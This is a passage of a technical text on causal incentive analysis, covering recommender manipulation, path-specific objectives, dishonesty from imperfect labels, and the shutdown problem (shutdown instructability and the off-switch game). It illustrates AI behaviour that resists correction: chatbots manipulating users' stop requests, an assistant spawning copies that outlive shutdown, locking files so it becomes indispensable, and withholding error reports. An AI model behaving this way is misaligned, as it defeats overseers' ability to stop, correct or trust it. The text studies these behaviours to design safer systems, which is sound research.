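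The test is sound because a policy can always do without a nonrequisite observation. Gender is independent of accuracy given the decision and the other observations. Any optimal policy that uses gender can therefore be changed to treat every applicant as though they had the same gender, and its expected score will stay the same.

Completeness is harder to prove because an open path shows only that a variable may be correlated with utility, and the correlation might not change which decision is best. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. When the path has no colliders, the agent must guess a coin flip that the observation reveals. A collider requires a second coin. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be independent coins that take the values 1 and −1, and let the utility be $D \times S_1$. The agent observes $W = S_0$ and $O = S_0 \times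 S_1$. With both observations, it can choose $D = W \times O = S_1$ and get a utility of 1 every time. Without $W$, it knows only whether the coins match, and its expected utility is 0. The same construction handles longer paths with more coins.

### What the decision responds to

A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable from outside would change the decision in at least one case. The policy stays fixed, so the intervention is post-policy, as defined in the previous section. A response incentive on a variable exists if every optimal policy responds to it.

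In the grade example, the minimal reduction keeps the link from school to prediction and drops the link from gender. A directed path still runs from race through school to the prediction, so the graph allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. If 90% of one racial group and 10% of another attended the strong school, changing an applicant's race would often change the school and therefore the predicted grade, even though race is not an input to the model.

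Soundness follows from the argument about nonrequisite observations. Some optimal policy uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If the reduction has no path from $X$ to the decision, $X$ doesn't affect that policy's decisions. For completeness, Everitt and colleagues adapt the coin game so that the signal gets through when $X$ has its normal value of 1, and setting $X$ to 0 erases it. An optimal policy matches the coin every time. It couldn't do this if its decisions were the same without the signal, so erasing the signal must change its decision in at least one case.

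A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as their race or gender, would not change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. Without that incentive, a predictor that sees gender could still treat applicants differently by gender, but its objective would not reward it for doing so.

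Value of information doesn't detect this kind of unfairness. In the original diagram, race has no value of information because the model already receives the school as an input, yet every optimal policy may respond to race. If the university hides the school from the model, the response incentive disappears and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Race then has value of information, because adding it as an input could raise accuracy to 66%. The redesign is therefore fair only while none of the model's remaining inputs carries information about race. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking value of information early to catch such unexpected correlations.

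### What the agent would gain from controlling

A recommender chooses posts and receives reward for clicks. Its designers want it to serve the user's interests without changing the user's opinions to get more clicks. A neutral post earns 0.5 clicks on average and a polarising one earns 0.4. But the polarising post also shifts the user's opinion, which adds 0.3 clicks. If $O$ is 1 when the opinion has shifted and 0 otherwise, the expected number of clicks is

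$$U = b(D) + 0.3\,O, \qquad b(\text{neutral}) = 0.5,\quad b(\text{polarising}) = 0.4.$$

The user's opinions have not shifted at the start, so a neutral post earns 0.5 and a polarising one earns 0.7. The polarising post is the best choice.

Value of control is the most this score could rise if the recommender also controlled another variable. If it could shift the user's opinion directly, it would do so and show the neutral post, which would get 0.8 clicks. The influenced opinion therefore has a value of control of 0.1. The user's original opinion has the same value of control if it carries over, because a neutral post would also get 0.8 clicks from a user who arrived with the shifted opinion.

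In the test for value of control, the minimal reduction removes paths that reach the utility only through information the agent can ignore. If no other path exists, an optimal policy that ignores this information scores the same however $X$ behaves. The completeness proof has two cases. If a path avoids the decision, a model can copy the value of $X$ along it to the utility. If the path goes through the decision, the switch from the previous proof works again because controlling $X$ lets the agent turn its signal on.

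A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. The recommender cannot choose the opinions a user arrives with, and a chess program cannot make its opponent resign on the first move, though both would gain from doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) concluded that value of control therefore overstates the incentives that affect an agent's behaviour, and introduced a narrower concept, now known as the instrumental control incentive.

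To find it, we ask what would happen if the recommender showed its chosen post but the user's opinion responded as though it had shown a different one. The optimal policy shows the polarising post, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = 0.7, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{O_{\text{neutral}}}] = 0.4.$$

The nested counterfactual on the right keeps the direct clicks from the polarising post but removes the opinion shift. Since the two values differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. In general, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision makes the two values differ for some set of observations. In a later post in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture this as splitting the decision into two copies. One copy influences the world only through the variable in question, and the other influences it in every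 other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

The graphical test follows almost directly. If the decision has no path to $X$, then $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent decides. If $X$ has no path to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect the utility. If both paths exist, suppose that each variable along them copies the one before and that everything else is zero. The agent chooses 1 and scores 1, but the score would be 0 if $X$ took the value that a choice of 0 would have given it.

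An instrumental control incentive does not always determine the agent's choice. Suppose the polarising post earned 0.6 clicks directly. The incentive would remain, since the shift in opinions would still raise the score from 0.6 to 0.9, but the recommender would choose the same post even if opinions never changed. Everitt and colleagues note that an earlier account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others is more refined because it counts only the variables that determine the optimal policy's behaviour.

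### Removing the incentive to change opinions

Penalising bad changes of opinion would require the designers to specify which opinions are bad. Everitt and colleagues instead use the previous section's design, which rewards the recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from the influenced opinion to the utility, and with it the instrumental control incentive. The recommender still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it tries to find posts that suit the user. It now compares 0.5 for the neutral post with 0.4 for the polarising one and chooses the neutral post.

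*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a more general method. It divides the environment into ordinary parts, which the agent may use to reach its goal, and delicate parts, which it should not use. Delicate variables are hard to define a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate variables. Training still starts from the true environment, but computes the score as if the delicate variables had developed under a default action.

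If $\bar{d}$ is the default, the recommender's objective is

$$U_{D=d,\;O=O_{\bar{d}}}.$$

This again gives 0.5 against 0.4 when the neutral post is the default. Freezing a model of the user's preferences is a special case. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals to stop agents from tampering with their own rewards have the same structure. Some objectives that make an agent indifferent to shutdown also ignore what the agent could gain through one particular path.

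One experiment tests the idea in a small simulated world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, while the short route earns 10 but is blocked by a person standing beside a river. The standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person always stays on the path, so it sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long route. If a random error makes it push the person in, it then takes the short route. The path-specific objective removes the reason to push but leaves the agent free to respond to the person's actual position.

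The choice of default matters because the objective scores posts using the opinion that the default would have produced. Suppose instead that the shifted opinion adds 0.3 clicks to polarising posts only. If the default is a neutral post, the recommender still compares 0.5 with 0.4. If the designers take the default from an existing policy that shows polarising posts, the opinion stays shifted in the calculation. The recommender then compares 0.5 with 0.7 and chooses the polarising post, as it did before, even though it has no incentive to change opinions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a trustworthy default policy where designers can simulate one. Otherwise, designers can estimate how the delicate variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value.

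### How the fix can fail

As the previous section explained, a click predictor trained on past behaviour may include the effects of earlier manipulation. If it has learned the full effect of the opinion shift, it will give the polarising post 0.7 and undo the fix. If it has learned only a share $s$ of the shift, the polarising post scores $0.4 + 0.3s$, which still exceeds 0.5 once $s$ is more than a third. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how users respond to each post when they see it by itself, before other posts have changed their opinions.

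Even a perfect predictor doesn't prevent side effects. Suppose the recommender can also show an alarming news story that earns 0.55 clicks directly and shifts the user's opinion. With opinion held at its baseline, the story earns 0.05 more clicks than the neutral post, so the recommender chooses it. The user's opinion then shifts, even though the recommender did not choose the story for that effect.

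Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require what they call stability, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the delicate variable must be unlikely to harm it. They point out that stability fails if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had earlier raised the related problem that an agent may systematically influence a variable without having an incentive to do so, when that variable is statistically related to utility.

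In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences but did not stop it, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. In an environment like this, designers would need to limit the drift itself as well as the incentive to cause it.

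Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Over several steps, an action may change an ordinary variable, such as how often the user visits, which then affects both future clicks and future opinions. To calculate the objective, designers need the value that visits take after the chosen action for the effect on clicks, and the value they would have taken after the default action for the effect on opinions. No experiment can show both values for the same user at the same time. Designers can calculate the result in a simulator, but in the real world they need further assumptions. They also have to decide which variables are delicate, an ethical question that the method does not answer.

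### Possible incentives and actual ones

Passing a graphical test means only that an incentive is possible. When the model in the grade example can't see which school a student attended, the graph allows race to have value of information. With the original numbers, knowing a student's race raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 66%. But if 70% of one group and 30% of the other attended the strong school, most students in both groups would earn high grades. The model would then predict high grades for everyone whether or not it knew their race, so race would have no value of information.

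The file-clearing assistant shows that a possible incentive can also take opposite forms, depending on the score. A path runs from the warning $W$ through the user's decision $S$ to the score $U$, so the assistant may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's decision. Suppose the self-check has flagged a fault. Under the original score, the assistant does best to warn the user, for an expected score of −5. This would fall to −9 if she responded as though there had been no warning, so the assistant gains from alerting her. Under the score for finishing, the assistant does best to keep quiet, for an expected score of 4. This would fall to 2 if she responded as though it had warned her, so the assistant gains from leaving her uninformed, even though the path is the same.

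A negative result is stronger because it holds for every set of numbers. It still depends on the arrows being correct, and every test except the one for value of information also requires the diagram to be causal in the full sense that the previous section described. A negative result also covers only what optimal policies need to do. A badly trained predictor may use gender even though gender is useless, and an optimal policy may use it to break ties. To find the strength or direction of an incentive, a modeller has to supply the functions and probabilities and calculate the scores.

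### Several decisions

Most agents make more than one decision. One workaround is to analyse one decision while holding the policies for the others fixed, but this can give the wrong answer because an agent that gained a new observation at one step might also behave differently at later steps. Another workaround is to treat the whole policy as a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that this works only with one agent and doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to.

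*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that a test for value of information proposed in 2000 is complete under a condition called sufficient recall. The test removes uninformative links one at a time and checks the graph again after each removal. Sufficient recall requires that the agent can always choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules its earlier decisions followed. An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and decisions meets this condition, as do some forgetful agents.

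The modeller has to check the links repeatedly because deleting one can make another useless. Suppose an assistant reads a file and writes a summary, then later reads both before making a decision. The summary adds nothing to what the assistant can read in the file, so the modeller deletes the link from the summary to the decision. The summary then affects nothing, so the modeller can also delete the link from the file to the summary, which had seemed useful while the summary could influence the decision.

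The coin game that proves completeness for one decision does not prove it for several, because an agent that also observes the coin at a later decision can match it then and ignore it at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore give the later decision a separate task, in which the agent must report one bit of a hidden string and the bit's position. The first decision determines which position the agent can observe, so the report reveals the first decision, and the utility can reward the agent for matching the coin there. The highest possible score is 2, and the agent can guarantee it only if it observes the coin at the first decision.

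The result doesn't cover observations of the agent's own past decisions. An agent can plan a particular first decision, so it doesn't need to observe that decision later, but the graphical test may still mark the observation as useful. Van Merwijk and colleagues added the test to the PyCID library and left response and control incentives over several decisions to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) studies the case without sufficient recall.

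### Training an AI system to report what it believes

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee that such a system answers honestly. Incentive analysis does not fully solve the problem, because different goals can reward the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

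Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee who relays a mistaken report from a trusted linesman is honest but not truthful. The two coincide when a system observes enough to determine the answer and is capable enough to work it out. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to train an honest system.

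But someone has to decide which answers are correct. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system earns reward for matching the labels. If the system can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes, it scores best by repeating them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally under such training is dishonest. This result assumes that the system's answers don't affect the environment beyond the reward.

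Accurate labels do not remove the problem. If 1,000 training examples are all labelled correctly, a system that reports its own beliefs can get a perfect score, and so can one that predicts what the engineer would say. But on 50 faulty programs whose bugs both systems can find and the engineer would miss, the honest system reports all 50 as faulty and the other calls them all correct. The impossibility proof applies whenever the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data and the training method does not favour one system over another when both do equally well in training.

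This proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and the theorem does not establish how often training would produce the dishonest one. Still, developers cannot establish honesty from good training scores alone. They need a reason to think that training favours honest systems, or evidence that does not come from behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings. They also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. If a system used unfamiliar concepts, it would also be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

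## Modelling a shutdown instruction as a causal problem

The methods in the previous section deal with incentives that designers have noticed in advance. People also need to be able to correct or stop a system when they discover a mistake later. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections, and they make four demands of it:

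1. It puts up with attempts to change it or turn it off, and ideally helps with them.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It stays correctable as it changes, and creates other agents only if they are corrigible too.

Some researchers argue that almost any goal-driven agent has a reason to resist shutdown by default, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's preferences, may count against resisting. Many goals would also be harder to achieve after a catastrophe that a shutdown could have prevented. Thorstad therefore considers a narrower problem,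 in which the agent must obey requests to stop, and not try to prevent them, only when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

Soares and colleagues treat the shutdown button as a small version of the general problem of correcting an agent. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt represent this sequence as a causal influence diagram and add the human's utility.

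### From the request to the shutdown

The diagram contains a directed path $D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$, where a dashed arrow means that other variables may lie in between. The right-hand column of the table gives the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Carey (2024) writes out this example in equations in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*.

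| Node | Meaning | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | the agent's early decision | $M$: manipulate the user (1) or respect her (0) |
| $H$ | the human's request, where 0 asks the agent to stop | $H = L$ if $M=0$, and $H = 1-L$ if $M=1$ |
| $D_2$ | the agent's later decision | $O$: stop (0) or carry on (1) |
| $S$ | whether the agent is still running, where 0 means it has shut down | $S = O$ |
| $U$ | the human's utility | $U = S(2L-1)$ |

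The extra variable $L$ represents the user's values. It is equally likely to be 1, meaning she would gain from continuing the conversation, or 0, meaning she would lose from it. She asks for what she wants if the chatbot respects her, and for the opposite if it manipulates her. Continuing is worth 1 to her if $L = 1$ and −1 if $L = 0$, and stopping is worth 0.

$S$ and $U$ have different meanings here than in the file-clearing example. In that example, $S=1$ meant that the user stopped the assistant, and $U$ was the assistant's score. Here, $S=0$ means that the agent has shut down, and $U$ measures how well things turn out for the human, regardless of what the agent's training rewards.

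Deciding to stop and stopping are separate nodes because one can happen without the other. Suppose the file-clearing assistant first starts three copies of itself on another server. When the user asks it to stop, the original does so ($D_2=0$), but the copies go on deleting files ($S=1$). A broken switch can also leave $S=1$ after the agent decides to stop. Conversely, a robot shuts down when a person unplugs it, whatever it decided. With a single node for both, the model could not represent a violation of the third or fourth demand.

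The human's request is a chance node, so the model doesn't assume that she acts rationally. The model covers only one request, but the modeller can apply it to a longer interaction by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem. $D_2$ is then the decision at that moment, and $D_1$ covers everything the agent decided earlier.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The first, obedience, requires that a request to stop always leads to a shutdown:

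$$P_\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

Suppose the chatbot respects its users but does the opposite of what they ask. It keeps talking to the half who want to leave, losing 1 unit of utility for each, and ends the conversation with the other half. The average utility is −0.5.

The condition uses an intervention because it has to cover requests that the agent would never normally receive. Suppose an office assistant runs every day, and stops when asked on weekdays but ignores requests at the weekend. Nobody has ever made a request at the weekend, because nobody works then, so the assistant has obeyed every request in the logs. But if an engineer sends a stop request on a random day, the assistant obeys with probability 5/7. An agent could also avoid all requests by charming or frightening its users, and $P(S=0 \mid H=0)$ would then be undefined, because $H=0$ never happens. Carey and Everitt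 call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the requests that people actually make.

Vigilance concerns the human. She is vigilant if she asks the agent to stop whenever, given what she knows, its behaviour would leave her worse off on average than a shutdown:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

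Here $\mathrm{pa}_H$ stands for the values of the parents of $H$, which include everything she knows when she makes the request. She may also ask when she doesn't need to, so someone who always asks the agent to stop is vigilant. The policy must ensure vigilance with probability 1. A chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them fails this condition. Users who want to leave ask to stay, and the chatbot obeys, so the average utility is again −0.5.

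The third condition, caution, requires that shutting the agent down would do no harm on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Without it, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant converts all of a user's files into a format that only it can open. The assistant's mistakes lose the user 4 points, but stopping it would lose her 10. So even though she is vigilant and the assistant is obedient, she keeps it running and ends up with −4.

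The modeller has to choose which neutral outcome zero represents. Caution concerns an average, so a shutdown may still do harm in particular cases.

These conditions correspond only loosely to the four demands. Obedience covers the first demand. It also covers much of the third and fourth, because $S=0$ requires a working switch and the shutdown of any agents the original has created. Vigilance differs from the second demand because it concerns what happens to the human's requests rather than what the agent attempts. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour because people can test it without access to the agent's internal workings. This definition also makes shutdown instructability a property of an agent and a particular human together, so the same chatbot may meet the conditions with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

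### Two policies with the same score

The table gives the human's expected utility for five chatbot policies. The middle column uses her original values. In the right-hand column, she only wants the chatbot to obey her, gaining 1 whenever it does as she asks and losing 1 whenever it doesn't. Her requests follow the same equation in both columns.

| Policy | Original values | Wants obedience |
|---|---|---|
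| Respect and obey | 0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulate and obey | −0.5 | 1 |
| Respect and invert | −0.5 | −1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

"Respect and obey" is shutdown instructable. Users who want to talk ask the chatbot to continue, the others ask it to stop, and it does what they ask. "Manipulate and invert" makes each user ask for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks, so the same conversations continue and the same ones stop. Measuring only the original utility would not distinguish the two.

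The second policy also ensures vigilance. Its user never needs to ask for a shutdown, because it already stops whenever stopping would make her better off. It fails only on obedience, since it carries on after $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$. If the user cares about being obeyed, she loses 1 point every time and would do better with a chatbot that was always off.

A chatbot that is always off is also shutdown instructable under the original values. Soares and colleagues rule this out in their formal version of the problem by requiring the agent to pursue its normal goal unless someone presses the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt's conditions cover only safety, so a separate objective is needed to make the chatbot useful.

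### Why the human does not lose on average

If a policy is shutdown instructable, the human's expected utility is at least zero. Carey proves this by sorting the situations in which the human might make her request into two groups.

1. In the first group, the agent's behaviour would leave her worse off on average than a shutdown. Vigilance means that she asks it to stop, and obedience means that it does. Her expected utility is therefore exactly what a shutdown gives her.
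2. In the second group, the agent's behaviour leaves her at least as well off as a shutdown would. This follows from how the groups are defined.

In every situation, then, she does at least as well as she would under a shutdown. Averaging over the situations, and using caution for the last step, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{\mathrm{pa}_H} P_\pi(\mathrm{pa}_H)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] \;\ge\; \sum_{\mathrm{pa}_H} P_\pi(\mathrm{pa}_H)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

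(Strictly speaking, the first group turns out to be empty, since an agent that has shut down cannot do worse than a shutdown.)

Suppose that in 80% of jobs a user sees nothing wrong with her assistant's work. On average, she gains 6 points if it finishes one of these jobs and 1 if it stops. In the other 20% she sees an error, and she would lose 20 points if the assistant carried on and 2 if it stopped. She asks the assistant to stop only when she sees an error, and it obeys. Her average is $0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 2 = 4.4$ points per job, compared with $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ if it always stopped.

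The proof assumes only that the agent obeys requests the human actually makes, so weak shutdown instructability is enough for the guarantee. The stronger condition matters when the human's values or habits change.

### Stopping without a request

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. An alternative is for the agent to work out when it should stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever, given what the human knows, its behaviour would otherwise leave her worse off than a shutdown:

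$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}_H] \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{pa}_H)=1.$$

Shutdown alignment has the agent's shutdown on the right of the arrow, where vigilance has the human's request. A shutdown-aligned policy that is also cautious guarantees non-negative expected utility. The proof is the same, except that it omits the step through the request.

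Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false, since "manipulate and invert" is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable. That policy depends on the chatbot knowing exactly how its manipulation affects people. Suppose the manipulation works on 90% of users and has no effect on the rest, and the chatbot can't tell which users are which. The chatbot then does the opposite of what the unaffected 10% want. The average utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while "respect and obey" still gives 0.5, so "manipulate and invert" is no longer shutdown aligned.

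Carey and Everitt prove a more general version of this point. A shutdown-aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, doesn't always shut down, directly controls whether it shuts down, and is uncertain enough about the human's values. The last condition means that whenever the human has asked the agent to stop, or has failed to be vigilant, the agent cannot rule out that a shutdown would be better for her. Such an agent has to let her make an accurate request and then follow it, rather than replace her request with its own guess.

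### When the human changes her mind

Another test of human control is whether the agent would still serve people who wanted something different. The AI researcher Alex Turner called an agent that passes this test non-obstructive, and suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigibility. Michael Dennis, also a researcher, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

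To examine these ideas, Carey and Everitt replace the functions for the human's utility and her request with new ones, and leave the agent's policy alone. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human is at least as well off as she would be if the agent shut down:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}].$$

A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant after it in every case where she was vigilant before. A policy is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

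One direction follows from the earlier proof. Obedience still holds after the change because $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ overrides whatever function determines the request, and vigilance still holds by assumption. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any policy that sometimes fails and construct a human for whom the failure is very harmful.

Suppose the user of the office assistant that ignores weekend requests gains 1 point for each weekday it runs. She now needs it switched off at weekends and asks it to stop, and she loses $\alpha$ points each day it ignores her. Her average per day is $(5 - 2\alpha)/7$, which is negative when $\alpha$ is more than 2.5, so she would then be better off with the assistant permanently off. Rarer failures raise this threshold but don't remove it. If she gains 1 point each time the assistant behaves properly and it fails once in 1,000 times, she is better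 off without it when a failure loses her more than 999 points. The conditions therefore require probability 1.

The result confirms most of Dennis's suggestion, but it does not depend on caution. An assistant that has locked up a user's files is still better for her than the same assistant switched off, so it counts as non-obstructive. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction, because "manipulate and invert" is obstructive when the user wants obedience. This is Carey and Everitt's main argument for relying on instructions rather than on an agent that acts on its own understanding of people's values.

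The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance excludes some realistic cases. A user might come to dislike the chatbot but become too attached to it, or too inattentive, to ask it to stop. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to her because her requests no longer reflect her values.

### The human's true utility

Both vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, which developers are unsure about. If they could write it down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an algorithm that takes this utility as an input would not be satisfactory, because a corrigible system is supposed to help people even when its developers get the utility wrong.

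Carey and Everitt reply that developers may be able to approximate the conditions without knowing everything people value. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, the agent could explain its consequences, and researchers could use interpretability tools to detect lying. To support caution, training could favour actions with small or reversible effects. The formal conditions define a precise target for these methods, although Carey and Everitt expect some of the methods to meet it with probability below 1.

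Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it could be useless if the system has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that a system that shuts down would ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that relying on an explicit human utility limits practical use, and proposes an agent with five separate scores. In order of priority, the scores reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on the scores are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that the best policy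 in a single round always waits for approval. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the bound on its probability of breaking a safety rule grows in proportion to the errors.

Even so, this design doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. A truthful agent may propose a harmful plan, wait for approval and receive it from someone who isn't paying attention. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that the agent benefits people, but has to assume that the human is vigilant and that a shutdown does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt's definition instead requires the agent's policy to ensure that the human is vigilant.

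### Manipulation that the conditions allow

A vigilant human asks for a shutdown only when the agent's behaviour as a whole is worse than stopping, so an agent can manipulate people without being asked to shut down if it does enough good to outweigh the harm. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 points and the manipulation does 30 points of harm, the total is still above zero, so the human need not ask for a shutdown. An agent may even manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good elsewhere.

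Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The file-clearing assistant is a counterexample for withholding information. Suppose its original score is also the user's utility, and it never reports what its self-check finds. Out of 1,000 jobs, 880 show no error in the log, and 80 of those have a faulty plan. Letting a job with no logged error run is worth about 7.3 points on average, so a vigilant user has no reason to stop it. She stops the other 120, the assistant obeys, and stopping does no harm. The silent assistant therefore meets all three conditions and gives her 6.4 points on average, even though reporting the self-check's findings would have given her 6.7 and prevented some of the faulty jobs. Vigilance requires only that the user decide well with the information she has.

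### Optimising within the three conditions

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm, constrained optimisation, which makes the three conditions into limits on an ordinary objective $R$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} P_\pi(\text{human is vigilant}) = 1 \\ P_\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1 \\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

If any policy meets the limits, the algorithm returns one, which is shutdown instructable by definition. The paper also analyses three earlier proposals. Two make the agent ignore its influence on the shutdown request, and the third has it learn the human's preferences. All three yield suitable policies only under strong assumptions.

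Suppose the chatbot earns a reward of 1 for each conversation it keeps going, and only 40% of users gain from talking. Without the limits, its best policy is to ignore every request, for an average reward of 1. With them, its best policy is "respect and obey", which gives it an average reward of 0.4 and users an average utility of 0.4. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to greatly reduce performance, though here the lost reward came from conversations that people wanted to end.

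Suppose the developers wrongly believe that everyone enjoys talking to the chatbot. By their measure, nobody needs to ask it to stop, so every policy appears to ensure vigilance. The best obedient policy is then "manipulate and obey". Under this policy, the 60% of users who want to leave ask to stay, the chatbot's reward rises to 0.6, and the users' average utility falls to −0.6. The policy meets all three limits when they are calculated with the developers' mistaken view of users' utility.

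Soares and colleagues had already raised a broader objection to designs of this kind. They argued that penalizing deception leaves the agent's reason to deceive in place and encourages it to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Unlike a penalty, a hard limit holds however large the reward, but an agent that gains from manipulation still has a reason to look for gaps in how its developers measure vigilance.

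Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent that never has such a reason. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) pursues this by changing the agent's goal. Training then rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. In navigation puzzles and code-writing tasks, systems with the new goal accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no updates came.

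## The off-switch game and its assumptions

A machine could also accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Someone who reaches for the off switch probably knows something the machine doesn't, so a machine that aims to help her has a reason to let her press it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small mathematical model.

The model belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's objective from their behaviour. The cooperative version is a kind of assistance game, the setting described earlier in which only the human knows the utility both players share. The machine has to learn it from what she does.

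### The diagram and the tree

A machine is considering an action, such as running a script on someone's computer. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or stops it.

| Node | Meaning | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | what the action is worth to the human | none |
| $D$ | the machine's decision: act, switch off or wait | none |
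| $H$ | the human's decision: allow (1) or stop (0) | $V$, $D$ |
| $X$ | whether the action goes ahead | $D$, $H$ |
| $U$ | the human's utility, which the machine also maximises | $V$, $X$ |

$X$ is 1 if the machine acts, or if it waits and the human allows the action, and 0 otherwise. The utility is $U = X \times V$, so stopping is worth zero. The information link $V \rightarrow H$ means the human knows what the action is worth to her. $V$ has no arrow to $D$, so the machine has only a probability distribution over $V$.

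Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The decision tree then has two halves:

```
V = +4 (probability 0.6)       V = -5 (probability 0.4)
|-- act          +4            |-- act          -5
|-- switch off    0            |-- switch off    0
`-- wait                       `-- wait
    |-- allow    +4                |-- allow    -5
    `-- stop      0                `-- stop      0
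```

The human knows which half she is in. The machine does not, so it has to make the same choice in both.

### Why waiting is worth more

A rational human allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth an average of $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$. Acting is worth an average of $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 5 = 0.4$, and switching off is worth 0.

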